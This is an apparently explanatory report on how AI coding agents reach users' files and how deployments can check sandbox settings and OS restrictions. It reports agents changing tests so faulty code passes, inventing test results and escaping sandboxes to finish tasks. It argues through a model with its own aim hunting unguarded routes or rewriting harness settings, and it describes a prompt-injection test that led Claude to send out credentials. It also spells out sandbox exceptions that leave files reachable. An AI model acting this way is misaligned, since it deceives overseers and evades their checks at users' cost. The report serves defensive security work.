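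The count of 21 is probably less complete than the count of 130 wrong actions, because a stolen key may leave no sign on the victim's machine, while a deleted home directory is obvious within minutes. In 8% of the reports that covered whether the victim knew, the victim never found out. Security researchers reported these cases, which typically involved credentials leaving the machine silently.

An attacker can also exploit inherited permissions without the model's cooperation. Zhong and colleagues give the example of running `cargo build` to compile a Rust project that uses a malicious library. The library's build script reads the user's SSH key and edits the shell's startup file. The approval prompt would show an ordinary build command, so the model could propose it and the user could approve it without either detecting the attack. The build script inherits the same permissions, so the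 same restrictions on reads, writes and network access would limit it.

### Faults in the harness

Zhong and colleagues find that the harness contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, more than the model did, although the counts overlap. Many of these reports involve design limits, such as a file tool rule that doesn't apply to the shell. Others involve bugs or misleading messages, and three published security notices about Claude Code show how serious these can be.

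The first, OSV's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025), describes a command-parsing error in Claude Code that let an untrusted command run without the confirmation prompt. To exploit it reliably, an attacker had to get text into the model's context. The attacker would supply the command through this prompt injection, and the user would have no chance to refuse it.

GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) describes an unclear warning in Claude Code. When someone started the program in a new directory, it showed the prompt "Do you trust the files in this folder?" The warning did not make clear that answering yes also allowed Claude Code to execute files in that folder without further confirmation. The program behaved as its developers intended, but users could grant far more than they realised. Anthropic rewrote the warning.

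The most recent of the three, OSV's *CVE-2026-55607*, describes a flaw that let a malicious repository run code outside the macOS sandbox by overwriting files in the user's home directory. The victim had to download the repository and run Claude Code on it. Anthropic has fixed all three flaws.

Code that gets past a faulty prompt still runs with the user's full permissions. Restrictions on reads, writes and network access all help, but only if something other than the faulty code enforces them. A sandbox around the whole harness that denied writes to the home directory would probably have blocked the overwriting in the third case.

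### A model pursuing an aim its user did not set

The concern here about this source of harm is based more on argument than on incident reports. Zhong and colleagues' classification has no category for it. They count 76 cases in which a model pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files it was asked to archive or changing a test so that faulty code would pass. These look like misunderstandings and shortcuts. They also say the agent "actively lies" in 11% of the reports that describe its reaction, such as by inventing test results, but a false statement is weak evidence of a hidden aim. Users and researchers have reported agents getting past sandboxes, though in one case Zhong and colleagues list, the agent did so to finish its assigned task.

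One reason to consider a model with its own aim is that protections against mistakes might not stop it. A rule that covers the usual routes will catch many mistaken commands, because they aren't aimed at gaps in the rules. A model with its own aim could look for the one route that no rule covers. It could choose a command that looks harmless to the person approving it, such as `python3 setup.py`. It could also rewrite the harness's settings or leave files behind for a later session.

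A model that inherits the user's permissions would not have to break into an account or steal a password to begin misusing them, and it could use the SSH keys in the home directory to reach other machines. Denying read access would protect the keys, denying write access would protect the settings, and blocking the network would make it harder for the model to send data out or reach those machines. These protections work only if the model cannot change the restrictions itself.

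The argument against designing for this threat is that strict limits already interfere with work. Zhong and colleagues attribute 41 reports to sandboxes that fit the work badly, including some that blocked test suites and builds. Repeated requests to rerun a failed command without protection then push users to turn the sandbox off, so a looser limit that users leave on is better than a strict one they disable.

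That objection is stronger against extreme isolation than against ordinary restrictions on files outside the project, which the deletions of 2025 already justify. If a model might have its own aims, the main added requirement is that a check should not depend on the model's own account of what it can access.

### Files that do harm later

A file that the agent is allowed to write can do damage after the session, when a trusted program on the host runs it with the user's permissions, as in Zed's Makefile example.

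Docker lists the files that deserve a look after each session. The right-hand column adds whose authority the code usually runs with.

| File | What sets it off | Authority it runs with |
|---|---|---|
| Git hooks, in `.git/hooks/` | Committing, pushing and other Git actions | The user's account |
| Build files, such as `Makefile` or `package.json` | Building the project or installing its dependencies | The user's account |
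| Editor settings, such as `.vscode/tasks.json` | Opening the project, in some setups | The user's account |
| Settings for automated builds, such as `.github/workflows/` | Pushing to the shared repository | The build service, often with the project's secrets |

In the last row, the harm occurs outside the laptop. An agent with no network access can edit a workflow file, and the user's next push sends that file to a build server that has network access.

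Docker advises users to run `git diff`, which shows changes to a project's files, before they run anything the agent touched. It warns that hooks do not appear in the output and must be checked separately. Plain `git diff` also omits untracked files, such as a new editor task. Zhong and colleagues note that Git skips whatever the user has told it to ignore. Having the agent work on a separate branch doesn't solve this. Docker's blog post recommends a separate branch for risky cleanups, but its documentation calls the branch option a convenience and "not a security boundary", because the agent can still reach the full repository.

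Restricting the agent's reads and network access does little against delayed harm, because the program that later runs the file has its own read and network access. Blocking writes to particular files works better. Claude Code's sandbox protects hooks and some settings files this way, and Cursor apparently does something similar. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *Shell/terminal sandbox fails to start on WSL2*, quotes an error from an attempt to mount `.git/hooks` read-only. The mount failed on that user's machine, and every sandboxed command failed with it.

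Coding agents usually don't need to write Git hooks, but many tasks require them to edit a `Makefile` or `package.json`, so a sandbox cannot simply block those files. The user then has to review them before running them, or run the build inside the sandbox too.

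## Transparent and opaque deployments

To judge whether any of these harms could happen on a particular computer, someone has to find out which files the model can reach. The people affected can do that in some deployments, but in others they cannot see which settings apply or which host folders a virtual machine has mounted.

A deployment is transparent to an observer who can establish its effective access from what the developer and operator disclose and what the observer can test, and opaque to one who can't. Effective access means the file operations that would succeed if the system attempted them now, by any route open to it. These labels are descriptions, not established technical terms, and they don't measure safety. For example, a harness launched as root with no sandbox is very transparent, because anyone who knows those two facts can work out that it reaches everything. Calling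 a deployment transparent without further detail doesn't specify who can see its access or which aspects of it they can see.

### Four layers of file access

Declared access is what an interface, a document or a settings file says the model can access. The combined settings are the rules that result when the harness merges every source it reads, such as the user, project and company settings. The restrictions in force are those that the harness, the operating system, a container or a virtual machine applies to the running processes. Effective access is what those processes can do to files as a result.

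Suppose a company tells its staff that an assistant can use only a folder called Invoices. One employee's own settings add the Downloads folder, so the combined settings allow both. The sandbox meant to enforce this fails to start, and the harness runs anyway, with only the checks on its own file tools in place. The assistant can then use a shell command to open the tax returns in the employee's Documents folder. Someone who read all the settings would know about Downloads, which the announcement left out, but would still wrongly believe that the assistant couldn't open the tax returns.

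Administrators can encounter a gap like this with Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application. For deployments on third-party platforms, administrators can list the folders that users may attach. In coding sessions on macOS and Linux, a sandbox uses this list to limit which files shell commands can change. Windows has no such sandbox, so the list does not restrict shell commands there.

A model can also have less access than its settings allow. In Cowork, the part of the application for general office tasks, a Windows user can attach a folder on a network drive. If the user connected the drive before Cowork's sandbox started, both the file tools and shell commands can use the folder. If the user connected it later, the settings are the same, but only the file tools can use the folder until the sandbox restarts.

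No one can fully determine effective access, because it includes routes that depend on undiscovered bugs. In practice, an observer can hope to learn the intended routes, test them, and find out what would still protect the files if one restriction failed.

### What each observer can see

The table shows which layers each of five observers can usually see. The harness and the model are programs, so for them "seeing" a layer means only that the information reaches them in a usable form.

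| Observer | Declared access | Combined settings | Restrictions in force | Effective access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes, from the interface and documentation | Their own settings, but not always the company's | Partly, with operating-system tools; rarely inside a virtual machine | Partly, by testing in a session |
| Administrator | Yes | The company's settings, but not always users' own | On managed computers; often not inside a virtual machine | Only by testing under the user's account and settings |
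| Harness | Only what its developer and operator supply to it | Yes, for the settings it loads | Those it applies itself, but not always an outer container's | Partly, by testing its own processes |
| Model | Whatever the prompt or a file it reads contains | Only if it can read the settings files | Only through the results of tool calls | Only for operations it attempts |
| Outside auditor | As much as the developer publishes | Only if the operator supplies them | Only with access to the running system | Only by testing that system or a faithful copy |

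Administrators are often well placed to know the settings. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex administrators can list the permission profiles that employees may select. Codex denies any profile not on the list, including those OpenAI adds in later versions.

Administrators may see little of the running system, and isolation is one of the causes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) recounts that corporate security teams asked why their endpoint detection software, which watches computers for signs of attack, could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine that Cowork used. The isolation that contained Claude also kept this software out, so Cowork appeared to it only as "an opaque hypervisor process" (a hypervisor is the program that runs virtual machines). Administrators could retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live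 monitoring. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* also warned administrators that audit logs did not capture Cowork activity. By October, Anthropic had added that activity to its Compliance API, which companies can use to retrieve records.

The model may have less information than any of the people involved. Anthropic writes that in Cowork's original design, Claude ran as an ordinary Linux user "with no awareness it was sandboxed". A harness may also give a model incorrect information about the model's access.

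An outside auditor usually starts from published material. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, records which information their developers make public. Published material can describe a product's declared access, but it cannot include the folders that one company has mounted into its own containers. To learn about those folders, an auditor needs to test the running system or obtain other evidence of its state, such as attestation, a hardware-backed signed statement of what a machine loaded.

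### The whole-disk mount in Claude Cowork

In Cowork's local mode, the user connected a folder, and Claude ran shell commands and code in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that the original version of this machine mounted the chosen folder and Claude's own settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible".

In July 2026 The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that on Macs Cowork had mounted the entire host disk inside the virtual machine, with read and write access. Accomplish AI, the company that found this, had connected only one folder. The ordinary account that ran Claude's commands could not see the larger mount, but Accomplish AI reported that a session could still read and change files across the Mac.

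Anthropic's sentence may have been true of what that ordinary account could see, but it was a poor guide to the risk. A failure of the restrictions inside a virtual machine can expose files that they hide, but not files that the machine never received. Anthropic had described six isolation mechanisms and had deliberately kept four of them minimal because it relied mostly on the other two, which the host enforced from outside. If Accomplish AI's account is right, those two did not limit which of the Mac's files were present inside the virtual machine.

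Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix, according to The Hacker News, although the same article refers to the problem as patched. The discrepancy probably arises because a newer version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, while people who chose local execution remained exposed. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been affected. It recommended that Cowork share only the folders users had connected, or at least make the larger mount read-only.

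The declared access did not change to match the July report. In October, Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic described the older version as "mapping in just the data you explicitly added to your session" (Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*). That is hard to reconcile with the July report unless Anthropic had altered the mount in the meantime or Rieseberg was describing only what the session's ordinary account could use.

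The local mode was therefore opaque to its users, whose interface showed one folder. Outside specialists who examined the virtual machine could learn much more.

By October, Claude Cowork ran in the cloud by default. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, local execution remains for existing desktop deployments, which on the Pro and Max plans means only tasks started on the device before 6 October. In a cloud session, the agent's code runs on Anthropic's servers and requests any local files it needs from the desktop application. The application checks each request and allows access only to connected folders. If the application is offline, the session cannot access the computer.

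This makes the route to the host's files easier to understand, and a user can close it by quitting the application. But the contents of any file that Claude opens go to Anthropic's servers for processing in a sandbox that the user's own security software cannot observe. The user therefore has a clearer view of the risk of deletion but has to rely more on Anthropic's description to judge the risk to confidentiality.

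### Purdue's withdrawn settings

Purdue University's computing centre, RCAC, runs clusters that thousands of researchers share. It used to publish a settings and permission file for each of five harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, opencode and Warp. It described them as deployed and enforced on the clusters and, on an index page, as the "canonical source of truth".

Purdue RCAC withdrew its harness settings after review and testing. *Harness Settings (Retired)* explains that each user installs and configures their own harness, which a system-wide settings file does not reliably control. RCAC now tells users to set their own permissions so that destructive commands need approval.

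Here it was the administrators who could not fully see which rules were in force. They had written the central files but could not assume that a researcher's harness would apply them. Publishing the files word for word did not help, because they showed only what RCAC wanted the harnesses to enforce. A researcher could have read the rules and concluded that a harness would refuse certain deletions when their own copy had no such rule.

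While its notice retiring the policy was online, Purdue RCAC still had an acceptable use page with the outdated claim that its published settings "deny the most dangerous operations outright". It now supplies files that describe each cluster to the model, and it says that none of the harnesses reads them unless the user sets that up. Even then, the files only inform the model, so the dependable limit is still the permissions of the researcher's account.

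RCAC does not name the harnesses that failed its tests, so its experience doesn't show that central settings never work. The University of Southern California's computing centre takes the opposite approach. According to USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, the centre installs a rules file for the model, a fixed set of permission rules and a check that runs before every action, and all three take effect when a user starts Claude Code or Codex. Supporting two harnesses instead of five may make this easier, since both let administrators impose settings that users cannot override. The scheme would not cover a researcher who installs a third harness. Purdue's reversal is a good reason to test the scheme from an ordinary user's account.

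### Open code and closed products

Anyone can read the code of an open-source harness, but a deployment also includes settings, mounts, a user account and a particular version. The same OpenClaw code can confine a model to an empty workspace or let it work directly on the host, depending on its configuration. An employee could study all of that code and still not know which folders the company had mounted. Anthropic released the code of Claude Code's sandbox "so the boundary is auditable", which lets outsiders check how the sandbox restricts a command but not whether a given user has turned the sandbox on.

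Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested the protections in four open-source agents. These were OpenClaw and three similar agents: IronClaw, a rewrite that prioritizes security; Nanobot, which has a deliberately small codebase; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. They installed each agent in its own virtual machine, using the recommended default settings wherever possible. A monitor attached to the kernel recorded what the agent's processes did, so the results did not depend on the agent's own account. After each test, they restored the machine to a clean snapshot.

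None of the four systems withstood every attack, and OpenClaw failed against all of them. Pirch and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's failures partly to its many features and partly to gaps between its documented security plans and its code. They also found that none of the four has a privilege boundary between its file rules and the code that processes incoming messages, a weakness that Zhang and colleagues had pointed out in OpenClaw. Complete sandboxing did work, as Nanobot with its sandbox on blocked every attack in the group designed to test sandboxes. Minor mistakes in IronClaw and NemoClaw each left an opening.

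An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three trials, so the results show which attacks were possible, not how often they would succeed. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, but the researchers turned it on because the project recommends doing so on Linux. A default installation has less protection, so the results may overstate Nanobot's safety. Although all the code was public, the researchers had to run the systems and monitor them at the kernel level to establish which protections worked, and few users could do the same.

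A closed product can be more transparent than this if its developer states the limits precisely enough to test. In its guide to Claude for Government, a version of its products for public agencies, Anthropic states which files a sandboxed shell command can read and change, where the sandbox doesn't apply, and how users can loosen it. By default on a Mac, sandboxed commands have Claude Code's usual broad read access and narrow write access, but an administrator can block reads outside the permitted folders.

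An agency can check these statements without the source code. It could put a harmless file outside the permitted folders on a Mac and have a sandboxed command try to read the file and then change it. According to the guide, if reading is not blocked, the command will be able to read the file but not change it. Any other result would mean that the guide was wrong or that someone had configured that Mac differently.

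Some of the most useful disclosures describe where a deployment's limits are weak. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that Codex lets commands read widely by default because compilers and other tools need files from outside the project. It adds that commands may therefore be able to read files containing keys. A user who reads this can protect those files themselves by moving them or blocking access.

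Untested documentation is weaker evidence. Willison (2026) complained in May that sandboxing products are "rarely thoroughly documented", which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praised *How we contain Claude across products* as an exception. Two months later, Accomplish AI's findings called into question that document's description of Cowork's mounts.

### The case for withholding details

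Developers have reasons to keep some of this information private. A list of the folders a sandbox leaves open or the programs it exempts helps an attacker find weaknesses faster, and a model might use it too. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and that more capable models are better at finding ways around restrictions.

Information meant for people can also reach models by accident. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. In 25 runs of the prompt, Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside server 24 times. When staff shared the prompt on the company's Slack to discuss it, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

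That is a good argument for restricting who can read a working attack, but a weaker one for hiding which folders a product mounts. Pirch and colleagues assume that an attacker already knows an agent's source code, default settings, log locations and tool names, an assumption they note is common in operating-system security. Anyone can get all of this for an open-source agent by downloading the program. A closed product can keep its mounts secret for longer, but Accomplish AI discovered Cowork's from outside the company. A model with a shell can also learn a good deal about its surroundings by trying commands, even if the documentation omits those details.

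Secrecy also deprives users of a choice. Someone who connected one folder to Cowork had agreed only to let Claude work in that folder. They did not know that the whole disk was mounted as writable, so they had no reason to move their SSH keys or use a different computer. Disclosure would not have made every user's consent well informed. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. But administrators and security researchers read documentation that most users skip, and they can warn everyone else.

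Users need to know which host folders the system can reach, whether it can change them, what enforces these limits and when that enforcement is off. A developer can disclose all of this without publishing a working attack. Anthropic takes roughly this approach with Claude for Government, publishing the limits and supplying the detailed threat model on request.

The division is hardest to maintain when a developer knows that a limit is broken and has not fixed it, because even naming the exposed folders then shows attackers what to target. This was the case for people who still ran Cowork locally in July. But Anthropic had already closed the report without a fix, so keeping quiet would not have allowed time for one, and users needed to know about the mount to decide whether to switch to the cloud.

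## Reading the settings at launch

The simplest startup check reads the harness's combined settings and works out which file access they permit. It doesn't open the files themselves, so it can run quickly before the harness starts, with no risk of changing them. The restrictions actually enforced may differ from those in the settings.

Searching one file for a line that turns the sandbox on is not enough, because a harness may merge settings from half a dozen places. The check has to follow the same procedure as the harness:

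1. Collect the settings from every source: the organisation's policy, the user's file, the project's files, command-line options and environment variables.
2. Discard whatever the harness would ignore, such as a malformed file or a setting in a place where it has no effect.
3. Combine the rest by the product's precedence rules, and fill the gaps with the defaults of the installed version.
4. Expand each path into a full location on the disk.
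5. Test the result for dangerous combinations, such as a shell tool with the sandbox off.

### Merging lists of folders

Claude Code has five levels of settings. According to Anthropic, an organisation's managed settings rank highest, followed by command-line options, the user's private file for one project, the project's shared file, and the user's own file for all projects. Some settings hold a single value, such as whether the sandbox is on. If two levels disagree about one of these, Claude Code normally uses the higher-ranked value. Other settings hold a list, such as the folders where sandboxed commands may write, and Claude Code joins the lists:

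**Single value = the value at the highest level that sets it, or else the default**

**List = union of the entries at all levels**

Suppose Alice works on a Linux laptop in the project folder `/home/alice/shop`, with the sandbox on. Her company's managed settings allow writes to `/opt/company-tools`. Her own settings add `~/.kube`, which holds the configuration for a server management tool, and the project's settings add `/tmp/build`. The first two entries come from Anthropic's own example of merging, and the third works the same way. Because the lists merge, sandboxed commands can write to all three folders, as well as to the project folder and a temporary directory. A startup check that used only the company's list would miss `~/.kube` and `/tmp/build`.

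Other settings can change that answer, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*. A permission rule that lets Claude edit files in `~/notes` also adds that folder to the sandbox's list, so a check that reads only the sandbox settings would miss it. On Linux, an entry for a folder that doesn't exist yet has no effect, so `/tmp/build` counts only if it already exists. If `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` is on, Claude Code ignores the project's entry, even though the setting's name refers only to reading.

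Merging also lets a user or a project widen the access the company chose. For reading, a company can prevent this with a setting that makes Claude Code accept only the company's own list of reopened paths. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warned that the list of commands exempt from the sandbox had no such lock, so developers could always add to it. That list still has no lock. But if an administrator has turned off retries outside the sandbox, Claude Code now ignores exemptions in the project's files, though it still applies Alice's own.

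### Settings that have no effect

An organisation's policy can reach a computer in several ways, including from Anthropic's servers, through a device-management profile, or as a file on the disk. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most of the contents of the others. For example, a security team might install a file that stops sandboxed commands from reading `~/.ssh`, and another team might later set a default model in the online console. Claude Code would then stop applying the SSH rule without a warning, because the console ranks higher than the file. A check that found the file and reported the keys as protected would be wrong. Administrators can merge the sources instead, and the `/status` command lists any that Claude Code skipped.

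If only root can read the settings file and no other managed policy exists, Claude Code starts without the company's policy. A boot-time check running as root would still read the file and report rules that never apply to Alice's session. The same problem can occur with Cowork, which runs on Claude Code. When an administrator requires Cowork to run entirely inside a virtual machine, the host's policy file is not present there.

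Some settings work only in certain settings files. For example, a project's file cannot turn off the sandbox's file restrictions, because anyone who downloaded the project would lose that protection. Alice's own file can turn them off, unless the company's policy includes file restrictions. One environment variable makes Claude Code keep the restrictions regardless of what any settings file contains, including the company's.

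If a user's or project's settings file is not valid JSON, the format Claude Code uses for settings, Claude Code rejects the whole file. A check that searched the file's text for a blocked path would still find the path, even though Claude Code had rejected the file. In managed settings, Claude Code checks each sandbox field separately and replaces most invalid on/off values with the strictest choice. An invalid entry in the company's list of forbidden paths suspends the company's lists of permitted paths until someone corrects the error. Before version 2.1.283, a single invalid value could make Claude Code drop almost all managed sandbox settings.

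All these rules would be hard to reproduce in an independent program, and the copy would become outdated as Anthropic changed them. Starting from the harness's own result is better where one is available. Claude Code shows its resolved sandbox settings in the Config tab of the `/sandbox` panel, and `claude doctor` lists managed entries that Claude Code discarded. The check then depends on Claude Code reporting its settings correctly, but a separate copy of the rules would probably contain more errors.

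### The same path in different files

The check must expand a relative path according to the settings file that contains it. Anthropic gives an example that blocks reads of the home directory but allows reads of `.`, the usual symbol for the current directory. In a project's settings, `.` means the project folder, so sandboxed commands can read `/home/alice/shop` but nothing else in Alice's home directory. In Alice's user settings, `.` means `/home/alice/.claude`, so the commands can read that folder but not the project.

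Alice would notice that mistake quickly because builds would fail, but a mistake in a rule that blocks access could go unnoticed for much longer. If she blocked reads of `./secrets` in her user settings, the rule would cover `/home/alice/.claude/secrets`, which may not exist, and leave the project's own `secrets` folder readable.

A leading slash can also cause errors. In the sandbox settings, `/tmp/build` is an absolute path. In Claude Code's permission rules, the same path refers to a folder inside the project, and the absolute path is written `//tmp/build`. A check that read both settings the same way would get one of them wrong.

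Products also differ in how they resolve overlapping rules. When one Claude Code rule blocks a folder and another permits a folder inside it, the rule with the narrower path applies. In Cortex Code, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, the list of blocked paths takes precedence, according to Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*. If Alice blocked her home directory but permitted the project inside it, Claude Code's sandboxed commands could read the project, while Cortex Code's should not be able to. A check written for one product can therefore give the wrong answer for the other, even if their settings have the same names.

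### An enabled sandbox with exceptions

For the last step, flagging a shell tool with the sandbox off is not enough, because Claude Code's `sandbox.enabled` setting can be true in a configuration that protects very little. The table lists other settings a check should look for, with the effects Anthropic documents.

| Setting, with the sandbox enabled | Effect |
|---|---|
| `filesystem.disabled` is true | Only the network limits remain, so commands can read and write wherever the user can |
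| `excludedCommands` has entries | Matching commands run outside the sandbox |
| `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is true or missing | Claude can retry a blocked command outside the sandbox |
| `failIfUnavailable` is false or missing | Commands run without the sandbox if it cannot start |
| `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` is true (Linux) | Commands can see information about other processes in the surrounding container |
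| `allowAppleEvents` is true (macOS) | Commands can launch other applications outside the sandbox |
| `allowNestedUserNamespaces` is true (Linux) | Code from a sandboxed command may end up running outside the sandbox |
| `network.allowAllUnixSockets` is true | Commands can connect to local services, including the Docker daemon |

The weaker nested mode lets Claude Code's sandbox run inside an ordinary Docker container. The sandbox normally creates its own version of `/proc`, the directory where Linux exposes information about running processes, but it lacks the privileges to do so in such a container. In the weaker mode, it reuses the container's `/proc`. Anthropic advises using this mode only when the container already provides enough isolation. Claude Code's settings do not list the host folders mounted in the container, so a check that reads only those settings cannot determine whether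 the container is isolated enough.

A single configuration can combine several exceptions, as in makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, a short guide for developers that aims to keep Claude out of folders such as `~/Documents`. Its configuration turns on the sandbox, blocks reading the home directory and switches off retries outside the sandbox. But it exempts every `git` command, probably because Git needs keys and settings from the home directory, and allows connections to all local sockets.

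Commands could still reach Documents through either exception. The command `git diff --no-index` compares any two files and prints the differences, even if neither file is in a repository, so an exempt Git command could print a private letter. Claude Code's permission rules still apply to exempt commands and may produce a prompt. If Alice's account can use Docker, a sandboxed command could use the sockets to reach her home directory through the daemon. This might happen without a prompt, because the configuration approves sandboxed commands automatically. A check that tested only whether the sandbox was on would pass this configuration.

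Exemptions can also be narrower than they look. The entry `docker` matches the command only when it has no arguments, and `docker *` does not exempt a line that also runs `npm ci`. If a setting is missing, its default may depend on the version. Before version 2.1.324, Claude Code approved sandboxed commands automatically by default; since then, it asks first by default.

All these rules concern the shell, so a check has to determine separately which files the built-in file tools may use. It can also list the local MCP servers that Claude Code will start, but the settings usually don't show which files those servers will open.

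### OpenClaw's security audit

OpenClaw includes a check of this kind, `openclaw security audit`. It reads the configuration, examines the permissions on OpenClaw's own files and lists its findings. Each finding has a severity and a fixed identifier, such as `tools.exec.security_full_configured`. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the command changes nothing when run without options and does not load the code of installed plugins. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* recommends running it after every configuration change and before exposing the service to a network. A launch script could also run it each time and read the results, which are available in a machine-readable format.

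The OpenClaw audit finding most relevant to file access is "exec filesystem drift". It appears when an administrator has disabled the tools that write and edit files but left command execution available, without a sandbox to limit which files commands can reach. The settings for the write tools are correct on their own, but the shell can still change files, so the audit has to check the tools together.

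Two other findings concern sandbox settings that have no effect because the sandbox is off. In one, the administrator has filled in the options for Docker containers. In the other, the configuration directs commands to the sandbox. The audit also looks for configurations that rely on OpenClaw's old default, which was to run commands in the sandbox. OpenClaw now automatically chooses where to run them.

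OpenClaw's audit reports `security="full"`, which omits approvals and lists of permitted commands, but labels the finding "not proof of a bug" because this is the intended default for a single trusted operator. The warning is therefore weak evidence of a problem. The audit also warns when a list of permitted programs includes an interpreter, such as Python, without stricter treatment of code passed on the command line. Alderson's `go test` example has the same weakness.

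Findings on file permissions have identifiers that begin with `fs.`. The audit checks whether other accounts on the computer can read OpenClaw's settings, credentials or saved state. It also covers symbolic links and folders that synchronise with other machines. These checks can keep other users from accessing the credentials, but they do not restrict the model when its commands run under the account that owns the files.

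The `--deep` option adds a test of the running Gateway, OpenClaw's background process, along with any audit checks that plugins supply. The `--fix` option restricts group chats that were open to anyone and changes the permissions on sensitive files and directories so that only their owner can use them. It doesn't disable command execution, so an administrator who runs `--fix` after a warning of exec filesystem drift still has to change the tools or the sandbox by hand.

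Administrators can suppress findings they have accepted. The audit then omits them from its summary but always adds a notice that suppressions exist. A model with a shell may also be able to edit the suppressions, since OpenClaw applies only its ordinary approval rules to commands that change them. A launch script should therefore check both the number of serious findings and whether that notice appears.

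### Flaws in the code that applies the settings

The settings show what a model can access only if the harness applies them correctly. Before version 2.1.224 of Claude Code, a rule that blocked `~/.aws/`, with a slash at the end, did not stop sandboxed commands from reading the folder. The same rule without the slash worked. A check that read the settings would have reported the cloud credentials in that folder as protected.

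Finding a flaw like this requires testing the program or examining its code. Zhang and colleagues examined code with ClawAudit, a collection of rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two tools that scan source code without running it. Semgrep looks for suspicious patterns in the code, while CodeQL builds a database from a program and runs queries on it. The tools' standard rules mostly target ordinary web applications, so ClawAudit adds 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries for faults that are common in agents. Some of these additions look for code that opens a file without first checking where a symbolic link leads.

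Zhang and colleagues tested the rules on security advisories, the public notices OpenClaw's developers issue about flaws they have fixed. OpenClaw published 602 advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and the researchers recovered usable vulnerable code for 446. They wrote their rules from the 229 published before 1 April and tested them once on the other 217, which they collected only after finishing the rules. The table shows each tool's recall on those 217, which is the share of known flaws it detected.

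| Tool | Standard rules | With ClawAudit |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% (47) | 66.8% (145) |
| CodeQL | 13.8% (30) | 75.1% (163) |

Recall on the first 229 advisories was within four percentage points of these figures, so the rules were not simply tailored to flaws the researchers had already seen.

Some of ClawAudit's largest gains were in detecting file access flaws. Fifteen of the 446 advisories concerned code that wrongly followed symbolic links. Semgrep's standard rules detected none of them and CodeQL's detected three, but with ClawAudit each tool detected 13. For path traversal, where a path containing `..` leads outside the permitted folder, recall rose from 16% to more than 80% with both tools. Either flaw can let a model reach files outside its permitted folder even when the settings correctly limit it to that folder. ClawAudit's rules did worst on incomplete lists of forbidden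 items, detecting at most half, probably because a scanner can't easily determine what a list should contain.

These figures make ClawAudit look more accurate than it is. Zhang and colleagues counted a flaw as detected if the tool flagged anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix that flaw. A tool that flagged every file would score 100% on that measure, and ClawAudit's extra rules flag more code than the standard rules alone. The researchers chose this measure because fixes often rewrite the surrounding code, which makes exact matching unreliable, but they acknowledge that it can count coincidental matches.

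Zhang and colleagues' test on live code suggests that false alarms are a serious problem. They scanned all 16,433 files of OpenClaw as it stood on 5 June 2026 and checked 25 findings from each tool by hand. Only three of each 25 were real, a precision of 12%. The sample is small, but they conclude that the rules need better filtering before developers use them routinely.

Scans like these belong in a developer's release process because they can take too long for a startup check. On a computer with 64 processor cores, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to four hours for each CodeQL query. A startup check can instead compare the installed version with the versions that contain known fixes. OpenClaw's audit does this for Node, the program that runs OpenClaw's code, and warns if Node lacks recent security patches. Claude Code has a managed setting for the oldest version that may start, which a company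 could have used to exclude versions with the trailing-slash flaw. However, Claude Code ignores the setting if an administrator enters an invalid version number. A version check also covers only published flaws, and OpenClaw was publishing almost six advisories a day in the period that Zhang and colleagues studied.

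## Inspecting the operating system's restrictions

A startup check can also inspect the running system to find out which restrictions apply to its processes. This can reveal a sandbox that failed to start, and it covers limits set outside the harness, such as those imposed by a container. The inspection doesn't open any of the user's files.

Linux provides much of the information about a process's restrictions through the `/proc` directory. A program that reads `/proc/self/status` gets a description of its own process, so the check must run where the tool calls run. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, when on, restricts shell commands but not the harness, so only a check run as a shell command would detect it.

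Any of these signals can make files look safer or more exposed than they are.

### User identity and capabilities

The `Uid` line in `/proc/self/status` lists four user IDs, and the kernel uses the last one to check file permissions. The `CapEff` line is a hexadecimal number that encodes which of root's privileges, called capabilities, the process can use. Its last digit is a sum that includes 2 if the process can override file permissions and 4 if it can read any file and search any directory.

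A `CapEff` line of zeros means that the process has none of root's privileges. This doesn't mean that Alice's photos are safe, because a harness running under her account doesn't need those privileges to delete them.

A process running as user 0 with a full set of capabilities may not have root access to the host. A process can create a user namespace, which is a private set of user IDs. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* explains that this requires no privileges and gives the process every capability inside the new namespace. The host still treats the process as the user who started it. The file `/proc/self/uid_map` shows how the user IDs correspond. A line reading `0 1000 1` means that user 0 inside the namespace is user 1000 outside it.

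Landlock can cause another false alarm because, from version 12, it can block a capability without removing it from the process's list. The documentation therefore warns against relying on that list.

### Mounts and namespaces

The file `/proc/self/mountinfo` has a line for each mount, with the source folder, the path where it appears and whether it is read-only. The source folder matters because a bind mount makes an existing folder available at a second path, which leads to "the exact same files" (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). A container with no mount at `/home` can therefore still have Alice's home directory at `/workspace`. The simpler list in `/proc/mounts` would show only the disk that the folder is on.

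A folder mounted read-only may still be writable through another mount. Outside a container, the mount table often has no separate entry for home directories because they are part of the main filesystem.

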